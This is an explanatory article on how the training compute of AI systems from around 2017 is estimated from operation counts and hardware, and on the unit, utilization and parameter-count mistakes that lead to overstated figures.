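# Estimating the compute behind AI systems of 2017, and how such figures get overstated

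## What a compute figure measures, and who compiled the figures for 2017

In artificial intelligence, "compute" is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to build or use a system. Researchers express it as a number of operations, which is a little under 10^19 for one influential translation system of 2017 and more than 10^26 for the largest language models of recent years.

The best-known AI systems from around 2017 include AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's London laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Google researchers also built the Transformer, a network design for translation that most language models now use, and the neural network that Google began using for its translation service in 2016. When developers didn't publish a system's total compute, other people estimated it from whatever the papers said about chips, training time and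 network size. Several widely repeated estimates were wrong by factors of between a hundred and a hundred thousand. Errors that large mostly come from mistaking one quantity for another, so the quantities need careful definitions.

### From a network to a number of operations

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a photograph as a list of pixel values, for example, the network multiplies the values by some of its parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with other parameters. The last layer produces the answer. Computing one sum from 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions.

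Before training, a network's parameters are random and its answers are worthless. To train it, the computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass) and compares the answer with the right one. It then works back from the last layer to the first to find how each parameter should change to make the error smaller. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The computer then adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats the process with more examples.

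Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition, and for many networks the amount hardly varies from one example to the next. The compute for a whole run is then roughly the number of operations for one example times the number of examples processed. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis behind most of the figures below, uses ResNet as its worked example, an image-recognition network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015. Its training went through 1.2 million photographs 128 times, repeating much the same arithmetic about 154 million times.

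A compute figure counts operations rather than training time or money. Training time means little without the number and speed of the chips, and the cost of the same operations depends on who is paying. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero's final training run at $35 million at the hourly price Google charged the public for its chips, and at around $3 million on the guess that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that.

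### Units

One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* includes subtraction and division in the definition, though almost all the operations in a neural network are additions and multiplications. An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or machine in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

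Many authors write "FLOPS" for both, and the reader has to tell from the context which one they mean. OpenAI does this too: the appendix to its analysis has "GFLOPS" for the work of running one photograph through a network and "TFLOPS" for the speed of a graphics card. (G stands for a billion, T for a trillion, and peta, which comes up below, for 10^15.)

Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum, and many papers count this pair, the multiply-add, as one operation. OpenAI counts it as two FLOP, as does *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the largest public database of such figures. One forward pass of ResNet takes 11.4 billion multiply-adds, which is 22.8 billion FLOP under this convention. An estimate that overlooks the convention is off by a factor of two, which is small compared with the errors mentioned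 above but is most of the margin of error that OpenAI allowed itself.

Both compilers also count each operation once, whatever the precision of its numbers. Chips are often faster with less precise numbers, so two runs with equal totals can place quite different demands on hardware. For some older systems, the relevant operations were on whole numbers, and Epoch AI records those instead.

OpenAI reports its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The "/s" in the name makes it look like a speed, but multiplying by a day turns it back into a quantity, as a kilowatt-hour is a quantity of energy. For the Transformer, OpenAI's 0.089 petaflop/s-days come to

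0.089 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

OpenAI also gives the unit as "about 10^20" operations. That is handy for mental arithmetic and about 16 per cent too high.

### Training, inference and development

*Training compute* covers all the operations in the final training run, which produced the finished system. For a program like AlphaGo Zero, it includes self-play, because the program learns from the games it plays against itself. Carey mentions a series of 4.9 million such games. Picking a move in one of them counts as training, while picking a move against a human champion does not, even though it takes the same sort of calculation.

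*Inference compute* is what a trained system uses when it runs, for example to translate a sentence or play a match. Each use takes little compute compared with training. ResNet needs one forward pass to label a photograph, and by the numbers above it would have to label about 460 million photographs to use as much compute as its training did. Popular products do reach such volumes. In 2018 OpenAI believed that inference took up the majority of all neural-network compute, which means that the size of a company's chip fleet was a poor guide to how much compute it had used to train any one model.

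*Development compute* is all the compute used before the final training run on trial runs, abandoned designs and searches for good settings. Papers often leave it out. Carey guessed that the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment cost $3 million to $10 million, compared with about $3 million for the final run, so development may have cost anywhere from almost nothing to about twice as much as the final run. Outsiders still have trouble finding out how much compute goes into development. When Epoch AI compared research spending on compute with the cost of final training runs at the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it had to take the research spending from the companies' financial disclosures.

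### OpenAI's figures

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and compute* in May 2018. They wanted a measure of AI progress that could be tracked. In their account, AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute. The first two are hard to quantify, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". The speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre would have been easier to look up, but they chose the compute that goes into a single model because they expected it to correlate best with how powerful the best models are.

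Their chart has 15 systems, from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made graphics chips popular for this work, to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. They included systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail. Where they could, they calculated the number of operations from the network's design, and otherwise they estimated it from the chips used and the training time. Both methods were meant to count the operations actually performed, which are far fewer than the chips could perform in theory.

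They aimed to be right within a factor of two to three, and in most cases they confirmed the figure with the people who built the system. That aim looks realistic for the better-documented systems. OpenAI gives results from both methods for five of them, and the largest gap between the two results is 22 versus 31. In a 2019 addendum on systems from before 2012, whose papers give less detail about the machines, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

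The table gives six of the values from that period and, for scale, one for a recent model, Grok 4. The six older values are converted from petaflop/s-days to FLOP at 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per petaflop/s-day. Epoch AI gives the Grok 4 figure in FLOP, so that one is converted to petaflop/s-days.

| System | What it does | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | translation | 0.089 | 7.7 × 10^18 | OpenAI |
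| ResNet (2015) | image recognition | 0.12 | 1.0 × 10^19 | OpenAI |
| Xception (2016) | image recognition | 5.0 | 4.3 × 10^20 | OpenAI |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | finding a network design | 22 to 31 | 1.9 to 2.7 × 10^21 | OpenAI |
| Google's neural translation system (2016) | translation | 79 | 6.8 × 10^21 | OpenAI |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | playing Go | 1,860 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Carey |
| Grok 4 (2025) | general language model | 5.8 million | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |

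These rows vary in reliability. The Transformer's value comes from a side list of notable results that needed little compute, for which OpenAI used only one method and warned of more uncertainty. It is close to Epoch AI's own count for the same system, 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about a tenth lower. The value for architecture search covers an automated search that trained 12,800 candidate networks, so by the definitions above it is development compute, not the compute used to train one network. The value for Google's translation system is probably the least reliable. OpenAI estimated the compute for a smaller run from its hardware and training time, then multiplied by about 32 to represent the production system, which had used far more data.

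AlphaGo Zero is a special case because OpenAI plotted it on the chart without printing a number. The 1,860 comes from Carey, who read it off the chart two months later for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and who thanked Hernandez for discussions. OpenAI's headline result was a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and dividing 1,860 by OpenAI's 0.0058 for AlexNet gives about 320,000. This confirms that Carey read the chart correctly, but not that OpenAI had plotted the point correctly.

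Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, using about 3,100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Leading developers often don't disclose these totals, and newer models may well have used more.

### What forecasters did with the numbers

Within weeks, Carey extrapolated the steady growth in compute to ask how soon the largest experiments would become unaffordable. Carey also asked when they would pass amounts of compute that might matter for human-level AI, such as the amount needed to simulate a human brain for the eighteen years of a childhood. Estimates of that amount range from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, and the median Carey used is about 7 million.

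If the figure of 1,860 is right, AlphaGo Zero had already passed the bottom of that range in 2017, but if it is ten times too high, AlphaGo Zero had not. Carey expected the largest experiments to reach the median within three and a half years if growth continued at the same pace. Grok 4, released seven years later, is still just short of the median at 5.8 million, though the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

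The table supports a fair objection to relying on compute like this. The Transformer has the smallest value listed, though it has probably shaped the field more than anything else in the table. OpenAI made a similar point in 2018, when it said that important results still came from modest amounts of compute and that huge amounts sometimes only expose an algorithm's weaknesses. Compute is only one of the inputs a forecaster could consider, and it is popular because the others are much harder to measure.

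### Epoch AI's database and its error ranges

The second compilation began in 2021, when a group of volunteers started collecting data on machine-learning models from published papers. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used the resulting data, which covered 123 systems going back to 1952, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The group then founded Epoch AI to continue the work. By November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, of which only 1,429 (38 per cent) had a figure for training compute, according to Epoch AI.

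For most purposes, the dataset by Sevilla and colleagues is now the place to look up a compute figure. It is only partly independent of OpenAI's figures, because Sevilla and colleagues followed the techniques in OpenAI's appendix where a paper gave no total, and they used earlier datasets as sources. When the two compilations agree on a system from 2017, they may agree because they share an assumption. Sevilla and colleagues also recorded only the final training run, because papers seldom report the runs before it. They described their data as biased in several ways and likely to contain mistakes.

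Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to most records, and each label stands for a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten:

- Confident: within a factor of 3 either way
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31

A "Confident" record of 10^19 FLOP means somewhere between about 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^19. The label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, number of parameters and size of the training data), so a record can have a poor label even when its compute figure is good, though compute is more often the least certain entry. "Speculative" figures may be based on leaks or on the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, separates totals that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated.

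The ranges allow for uncertainty in the inputs, such as how much of their peak speed the chips reached. They don't cover the mistake of using the wrong quantity, such as counting the chips that run a finished system instead of the chips that trained it. An estimate with that mistake can be off by more than a factor of 31 and still look careful.

Even the narrowest range of uncertainty can change the answer to a forecasting question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and it cites Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as the largest run at the time. That estimate is half the threshold, so if it is too low by a factor of three, Grok 4 had already passed the threshold when the question opened.

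## Counting the operations in a training run

If a paper describes its network and training data in enough detail, a reader can work out the training compute by multiplication:

training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the product of the last two numbers is the number of examples the network processed, including repeats. This form of the formula comes from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide to the methods OpenAI used in 2018. The formula is usually more exact than an estimate from chips and training time, which tends to require guessing how close the chips came to their peak speed.

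### Why the factor is three

Take a single parameter in an ordinary layer, where it links one input to one output. In the forward pass, it takes one multiply-add. The backward pass starts from an error signal, a number for how strongly the final error depends on that output. The computer uses the signal twice:

- It multiplies the signal by the input to find how the parameter should change, and adds the result to a total for the batch (the group of examples it processes between two adjustments of the parameters).
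- It multiplies the signal by the parameter and adds the product to the error signal for the input, which the computer needs when it reaches the layer before.

The backward pass takes two multiply-adds for every one in the forward pass. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so the total is six FLOP per parameter per example, as long as the layer uses each parameter once.

Epoch AI examined the exceptions in a separate analysis. The first layer has no layer before it, so the computer can skip the second of the two steps, and the backward pass takes only as much computation as the forward pass. The computer also adjusts the parameters once per batch, which takes two FLOP per parameter with the simplest method and about 18 with Adam, a popular one. If every batch is a single example, even the simplest method can raise the backward pass to three times the forward pass. With 256 examples in a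 batch, Adam's 18 FLOP are about 1 per cent of the work. For deep networks trained in large batches, which include nearly all the well-known systems, total training compute is very close to three times that of the forward pass.

Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. This adds a second forward pass through the affected layers, raising their factor from three to four. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to estimate compute for the thresholds in EU law, allow developers to leave out the repeated operations. The factor of three applies only to examples the network learns from. When a program like AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, it also runs forward passes just to choose moves, and those have a factor of one.

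### ResNet as a worked example

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, give 11.3 billion operations for one forward pass of their largest ResNet, which has 152 layers. OpenAI used 11.4 billion and called the network "Resnet-151", but neither slip matters. These operations are multiply-adds, so the calculation needs a 2 to turn them into FLOP and a 3 for the forward and backward passes:

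11.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 images × 128 epochs ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP

The number of images is easy to check. Kaiming He and colleagues trained for up to 600,000 updates with 256 images each, or 153.6 million images in total. Their training set had 1.28 million images, so they ran 120 epochs. OpenAI's figure of 128 epochs presumably came from dividing 153.6 million by a rounded 1.2 million. Multiplying 128 by 1.2 million still gives the right total, but multiplying it by the paper's 1.28 million gives a total that is too high, though only by 7 per cent. Multiplying updates by batch size is safer because it doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

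Many papers give no operation count, and then someone has to go through the layers. OpenAI did this for DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. Its three main layers take 1.23, 0.66 and 0.66 million multiply-adds, about 2.5 million in all. Training took 5 million updates with 32 examples each, so the total is

2.5 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 10^6 × 32 ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP,

or about one four-thousandth of ResNet's.

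### The size of the usual mistakes

The table shows the effect of several mistakes on the ResNet figure.

| Calculation | Result in FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.05 × 10^19 | |
| Reading multiply-adds as FLOP | 5.3 × 10^18 | 2 times too low |
| Doubling the multiply-adds twice | 2.1 × 10^19 | 2 times too high |
| Forgetting the backward pass | 3.5 × 10^18 | 3 times too low |
| Reading multiply-adds as FLOP and forgetting the backward pass | 1.8 × 10^18 | 6 times too low |
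| Counting one epoch instead of 128 | 8.2 × 10^16 | 128 times too low |
| Counting updates instead of images | 4.1 × 10^16 | 256 times too low |

The multiply-add mistake is common because authors use the same word for both units. Kaiming He and colleagues write "FLOPs (multiply-adds)", while the layer formulas in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) count the multiplication and the addition separately. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) uses both conventions. Its "ops/timestep", the operations per word, counts a multiply-add as one operation and covers only the forward pass. Its chip speeds count a multiply-add as two and include the backward pass, so combining the two sets of numbers without converting them gives an error of a factor of about six.

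Another easy mistake is to double the operation count twice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts a forward pass at roughly two "add-multiply operations" per parameter. The two already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so a reader who takes the phrase literally will double the number again.

If a network's layers use each parameter once per word, the number of parameters in those layers shows which unit a paper used. A published count per word equal to that number is in multiply-adds, and one twice as large is in FLOP. One of the plain language models in the tables by Shazeer and colleagues has 8.4 million parameters in its main layers and takes 8.4 million operations per word, so the unit must be the multiply-add.

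Mistakes about the number of examples cause larger errors, because batch sizes and epochs are often in the hundreds. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for 164 epochs. The training compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but someone who overlooked the epochs would get 10^21. Authors also count passes differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) has a term for the number of repetitions after the first pass, so one repetition means two epochs.

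When a paper gives both epochs and updates, the reader can check one against the other. Shazeer and colleagues trained for 10 epochs on a collection of 829 million words, and they also describe this training as 27,000 updates of roughly 300,000 words each. The epochs give a total of 8.3 billion words and the updates give 8.1 billion. These totals nearly match, so the reader has understood all four numbers correctly.

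Profilers, which count operations automatically, don't remove the need for such checks. Marius Hobbhahn tried several on 13 image-recognition networks. They mostly agreed on the forward pass, once Hobbhahn had allowed for some counting a multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Only a tool from the chip maker Nvidia also counted the backward pass, and it was unreliable. It recorded nothing for some operations and counted a single operation in one network 16 times. Its count per image also changed with the batch size, though it shouldn't. When asked later, Hobbhahn had not tested any newer profilers, so these faults may be gone. On this evidence, it is sensible to let the software count a forward pass, find out which convention it uses, and multiply by three by hand.

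### Why parameters are a poor guide to operations

A paper is more likely to state a network's number of parameters than its number of operations. The number of parameters is enough to calculate the operations in layers that use each parameter once per example. But image-recognition networks mostly consist of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. One of ResNet's layers has 64 filters, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 points with 64 values per point, which makes 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 parameters. The computer applies them at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so the layer takes 116 million multiply-adds.

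The layers that He and colleagues list add up to about 60 million parameters. The average parameter is therefore used in about 190 multiply-adds per image, so an estimate that assumed one multiply-add per parameter would be about 190 times too low. AlexNet has about as many parameters as this ResNet but needs only 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, a fifteenth as many. *Performance Analysis of Deep Learning Workloads on Leading-edge Systems* (2019) explains that they differ because ResNet is almost entirely convolutional.

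The formula for a convolutional layer is itself a source of errors. With D filters of K by K points, C values per point and an output of H by W positions, the layer takes about

2 × K² × C × D × H × W FLOP.

Epoch AI's guide has this formula in its table of layers, but its worked example leaves out K² and squares the image's height and width instead. For an image of 400 by 400 pixels and filters of 5 by 5, the example gives 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP instead of the correct 1.6 × 10^8. The layer's figure is therefore 6,400 times too high, and the total for the example's small network is about 700 times too high. Comparing that total with a known system would have exposed the mistake, because 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP for a toy network trained on 128,000 short image sequences is slightly more than OpenAI's figure for the Transformer. In May 2026, the table of layers on Epoch AI's current methods page still had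 the wrong formula.

Language models have the opposite problem, because some of their parameters do little or no arithmetic. An embedding table stores a list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary, and the computer just looks up the list it needs. One older model in the comparison by Shazeer and colleagues has 0.8 billion parameters, but only 2.4 million of them are outside the embedding table and the output layer, which scores candidates for the next word. Using the whole output layer for every prediction would mean scoring all 793,471 words in the vocabulary, which would take a lot of computation, so the developers scored only a sample of them during training.

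Even for ordinary Transformers, researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the relationship between model size and performance was much cleaner without them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Chinchilla, a later study of the same relationship, included them. The choice makes little difference for large models. But one of the smallest networks that Kaplan and colleagues trained, with two layers, has 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 7 million with them, so the two conventions give compute figures that differ by a factor of about 18. The higher figure is better here because the output layer scores all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary, which takes most of the network's arithmetic.

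### The rule of six and a model with 137 billion parameters

The usual shortcut for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six is the six FLOP per parameter explained above. Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule for dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. It works acceptably for the 2017 Transformer, giving about 1.4 times Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count.

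The rule undercounts even for dense Transformers, which *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) also mentions. Transformers compare each token with earlier ones, a step called attention, and the rule misses this arithmetic because the comparisons have no parameters of their own. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this arithmetic to the rest is the number of tokens the model handles at once, divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). At 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, the comparisons add 5 per cent. At 131,072 tokens and a width of 4,096, they take 2.7 times as much arithmetic as everything else, so the rule counts little more than a quarter of the total.

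The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent and recommends the rule only for "some dense" large language models. Its definition of "large" mistakenly compares a twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compared it with the model's width. A model with a billion parameters would therefore pass the Commission's test with texts of up to several billion tokens, however much arithmetic it took to compare the tokens with one another.

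The rule fails completely for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and another network that selects a few of them to process each word. The largest language model by Shazeer and colleagues has 131,072 experts with about a million parameters each, and uses four of them per word. It has 137.7 billion parameters in total but needs only 9.7 million multiply-adds per word in the forward pass. A comparable model without experts needs 8.4 million, so adding more than 137 billion parameters increased the arithmetic by only 15 per cent.

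They trained the model on about 100 billion words in a single epoch. Treating words as tokens, the rule gives

6 × 137.7 × 10^9 × 10^11 ≈ 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

while counting the operations gives

9.7 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The rule's estimate is about 14,000 times too high. The operation count is itself slightly low because the published figure of 9.7 million leaves out the output layer. In similar models, the experts accounted for about half of the published operations and 37 to 46 per cent of all operations, which suggests that the output layer added at most a third. Even with that added, the rule's estimate would be more than 10,000 times too high. On a chart of compute over time, it would put this model at about half of AlphaGo Zero's total, although the model took roughly as much compute as the Transformer.

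Epoch AI avoids this error by counting only the experts that are active for each input. A reader can't tell from the number of parameters which of two models took more compute. Shazeer and colleagues also built a translation model with 8.7 billion parameters, 31 times as many as Google's translation system of 2016, but it needs 85 million multiply-adds per word, compared with 214 million for Google's system.

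Checking the estimate for the largest language model against the reported hardware would have exposed the mistake. Shazeer and colleagues trained the model on 128 graphics chips and measured an average of 0.30 × 10^12 FLOP/s on each. At that speed, 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP take less than two days, while 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have taken 68 years.

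## Estimating from chips and training time

Hardware details can replace an operation count as well as check one. If a paper names its chips and gives the training time, then

training compute = number of chips × peak performance × training time × utilization

Peak performance is a chip's theoretical maximum speed, and utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieved. The answer is in FLOP if speed is in FLOP/s and time is in seconds, or in petaflop/s-days if speed is in petaflop/s and time is in days.

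Papers from this period often state the number of chips and the training time, and the manufacturer's data sheet lists each chip's peak performance. Few papers state the utilization, so the estimator usually has to guess it.

### AlexNet and Xception

The developers of AlexNet trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580s, which are graphics cards for playing video games. OpenAI took the middle of that range, a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) per card and a utilization of 33 per cent:

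2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI's hardware estimate for AlexNet is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Its operation count gives 0.0054. The count depends on the network's design and the number of images, and the hardware estimate uses neither, so their close agreement is good evidence for both figures.

OpenAI had no operation count for Xception, so that figure depends entirely on the hardware:

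60 × 0.0085 petaflop/s × 30 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 petaflop/s-days

The 30 days in OpenAI's estimate are for a run on JFT, a large collection of photographs inside Google. Chollet's *Xception* (2016) reports that runs on JFT took over a month, and that Chollet stopped them early because finishing would have taken more than three months. Runs on ImageNet, the much smaller public collection also used for AlexNet and ResNet, took about three days each, so each used about a tenth as much compute, or 0.5 petaflop/s-days.

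The peak speed is less certain. A K80 is a card with two chips on it, and 8.5 TFLOP/s is roughly the peak of the whole card at its highest clock setting. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives 8.7 TFLOP/s for that peak, but only 2.8 for a single chip at the normal setting. Google used the normal setting in its data centres because the higher one would have meant fewer cards per server. Software normally lists each chip as a separate GPU, so Chollet's "60 NVIDIA K80 GPUs" may well be 60 chips on 30 cards. At 2.8 TFLOP/s each, 60 chips would put Xception's training at about 1.7 petaflop/s-days, a third of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI checked most of its figures with the developers and may have known that Chollet meant cards. It also used 8.5 TFLOP/s for Google's translation system, so the same doubt applies there.

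### Why a third of peak

A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues measured the effect on Google's first TPU, a chip for running trained networks. The chip had to use each byte it fetched in about 1,350 multiply-adds to keep its arithmetic units busy. One of Google's networks handled 200 examples at a time, so it used each parameter only 200 times per fetch. This limited it to 200/1,350, or 15 per cent, of peak speed, and in practice it reached 13 per cent.

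GPUs of the time had much faster memory relative to their arithmetic speed. The K80 needed only about 9 multiply-adds per byte read from memory to run at full speed. But training adds other delays, because the chips have to exchange results before they adjust the parameters. Some layers are also the wrong size to fill all of a chip's arithmetic units. Epoch AI notes that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, which makes newer chips harder to keep busy.

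OpenAI assumed 33 per cent utilization for GPUs, based on experience, and 17 per cent for ordinary processors (CPUs). It gives both an operation count and the hardware for five systems, which makes it possible to test the GPU figure. Dividing the counted operations by the number the chips could have done at full speed gives the actual utilization. Both amounts in the table are in petaflop/s-days.

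| System | Hardware | At full speed | Counted | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012), image recognition | 2 GTX 580s, 5.5 days | 0.017 | 0.0056 | 32% |
| VGG (2014), image recognition | 4 Titan Blacks, 15 days | 0.31 | 0.099 | 32% |
| Seq2Seq (2014), translation | 8 K20s, 10 days | 0.28 | 0.13 | 46% |
| Deep Speech 2 (2015), speech recognition | 16 Titan Xs, 5 days | 0.48 | 0.29 | 61% |
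| Neural architecture search (2016) | 800 K40s, 28 days | 94 | 22 | 24% |

The counts in the table were recalculated by multiplying OpenAI's inputs, and four of the five differ from OpenAI's printed results. The difference is less than 5 per cent for AlexNet, VGG and Deep Speech 2. For Seq2Seq, the inputs give 0.13, but OpenAI printed 0.085.

The average is 39 per cent, and in all five cases a guess of 33 per cent is right within a factor of two. The guess can still be far off for unusual designs. The mixture-of-experts model with 137 billion parameters averaged 0.30 TFLOP/s on K40 chips with a peak of 4.2, a utilization of 7 per cent. A guess of 33 per cent would make the hardware estimate for that model almost five times too high.

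Epoch AI suggests assuming a utilization of 30 per cent for large language models and 40 per cent for other networks. In its experiments with image-recognition networks on single GPUs, utilization ranged from 30 to 75 per cent, so real runs can differ by much more than the 10 points between its suggested values.

Measured speeds are better than any of these guesses. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) used them in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* to calculate the energy use of several models. On the Transformer (Big), the larger of the two main versions of the 2017 Transformer, they measured 6.7 TFLOP/s per chip on NVIDIA's P100 and 28.8 on Google's second TPU. OpenAI told them that the V100, the P100's successor, averaged 24.6 TFLOP/s while training the language model GPT-3. Google's third TPU averaged between 34 and 48 on four large language models, and 61 on the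 Transformer (Big), so the speed of the same type of chip can differ by almost a factor of two between models.

### Reading a data sheet

The next table lists the chips behind most of the well-known systems of 2012 to 2018, with speeds in TFLOP/s. The peak speeds for older GPUs are the ones OpenAI used, except for the K80. Jouppi and colleagues give the K80's peaks and the first TPU's speed. NVIDIA publishes the peaks for the P100 and V100, and Patterson and colleagues give the peaks for the later TPUs and all the measured speeds. Two peaks in one cell are for two versions of the same product.

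| Chip | Peak, 32-bit numbers | Peak, shorter numbers | Measured in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 1.58 | | |
| K20 | 3.5 | | |
| K40 | 4.2 | | |
| K80 | 8.7 per card, 2.8 per chip at the normal setting | | |
| P100 | 9.3 or 10.6 | 18.7 or 21.2 (16-bit) | 6.7 |
| V100 | 14 or 15.7 | 112 or 125 (16-bit, tensor cores) | 24.6 |
| First TPU (2015) | | 92 (8-bit whole numbers) | cannot train |
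| Second TPU (2017) | | 46 (16-bit) | 24 to 28.8 |
| Third TPU (2018) | | 123 (16-bit) | 34 to 61 |

Choosing the wrong column is an easy mistake, and for the V100 it can change the estimate by a factor of about eight. Computers normally store a number with a decimal point in 32 bits, which data sheets call single precision. A chip can work faster with 16 bits (half precision), and the V100 also has tensor cores, special units that multiply whole blocks of 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA gives the faster version of the V100 a peak of 15.7 TFLOP/s in single precision and 125 with tensor cores. The July data sheet, NVIDIA's *Tesla V100* (2017), lists 15 and 120, so the choice of edition makes little difference.

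The GPT-3 run shows how to tell which column applies. It averaged 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip, which is more than the single-precision peak, so it must have used the tensor cores. Assuming a third of the single-precision peak would have given 5.2 TFLOP/s, almost five times too low. For a small research project in 2018, the likelier mistake is to assume the tensor cores were used and overestimate the compute. Epoch AI advises assuming single precision for work before 2019, because researchers rarely used 16-bit numbers then, but makes an exception for big models from companies, which have engineers to adapt the software. It also warns that tensor cores often need layers of particular sizes, such as multiples of 8, to get near their full speed.

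A utilization figure is of little use unless the estimator knows which peak it refers to. The P100's actual speed of 6.7 TFLOP/s is 63 to 72 per cent of its single-precision peak but only about a third of its half-precision peak. Patterson and colleagues' figure of 35 per cent is based on a half-precision peak of 19 TFLOP/s. Applying that 35 per cent to the single-precision peak would give about half the actual speed.

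Leaving out utilization treats the peak as the actual speed. By the measurements above, that makes an estimate 1.6 times too high for the second TPU on the Transformer (Big) and five times too high for the V100 on GPT-3. A similar confusion affected AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which put the world's total at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the analysis hadn't distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably maximums. As a check, AI Impacts had also calculated that training PaLM, a large Google language model, took about 0.01 per cent of that capacity. Because this compares operations performed with peak capacity, the training must have occupied a larger share of the world's chips.

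Another kind of error comes from treating the first TPU as a training chip. Its 92 trillion operations per second are additions and multiplications of 8-bit whole numbers, which are not FLOPs by the usual definition. Jouppi and colleagues describe a chip that Google designed only for inference, while it bought GPUs for training. Even at inference, the chip averaged just 21.4 trillion operations per second across six of Google's networks. If a system trained on K80 chips and an estimator assumed the same number of first-generation TPUs, the estimated peak speed would be 33 times too high. If a 2016 paper mentions TPUs, they can't have been used for training, since the second TPU only arrived in 2017.

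The usual difficulty with the second-generation TPU is that "TPU" can mean either a chip or a board. Google rented the chips to customers on boards of four and called each board a Cloud TPU. The board's advertised speed was 180 TFLOP/s, 1.5 times the V100's 120. On the Tom's Hardware forum, hahmed330 objected that the V100 was 2.6 times faster per chip, which is about right, since each TPU chip had a peak of about 45 TFLOP/s. An estimate that uses the board's speed for each chip is four times too high, and the opposite mistake makes it four times too low.

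Each chip on the board also has two cores, so a reference to eight TPU cores means one board. The formula in Epoch AI's guide multiplies peak performance by the "# of cores", but data sheets give the peak for a whole chip. Taking the formula literally therefore doubles the estimate for the second TPU. For a V100, which NVIDIA lists as having 5,120 "CUDA cores", the estimate would be 5,120 times too high, though that error is easy to notice.

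Some papers give training time in GPU-days, the number of days multiplied by the number of chips. Eight chips running for 3.5 days make 28 GPU-days, and multiplying that figure by eight again would make the estimate eight times too high. If a paper doesn't name its chip, Epoch AI suggests using the average for the year, which for 2017 is 5.8 TFLOP/s in single precision. That average is about half the peak of a P100 and twice that of a single K80 chip.

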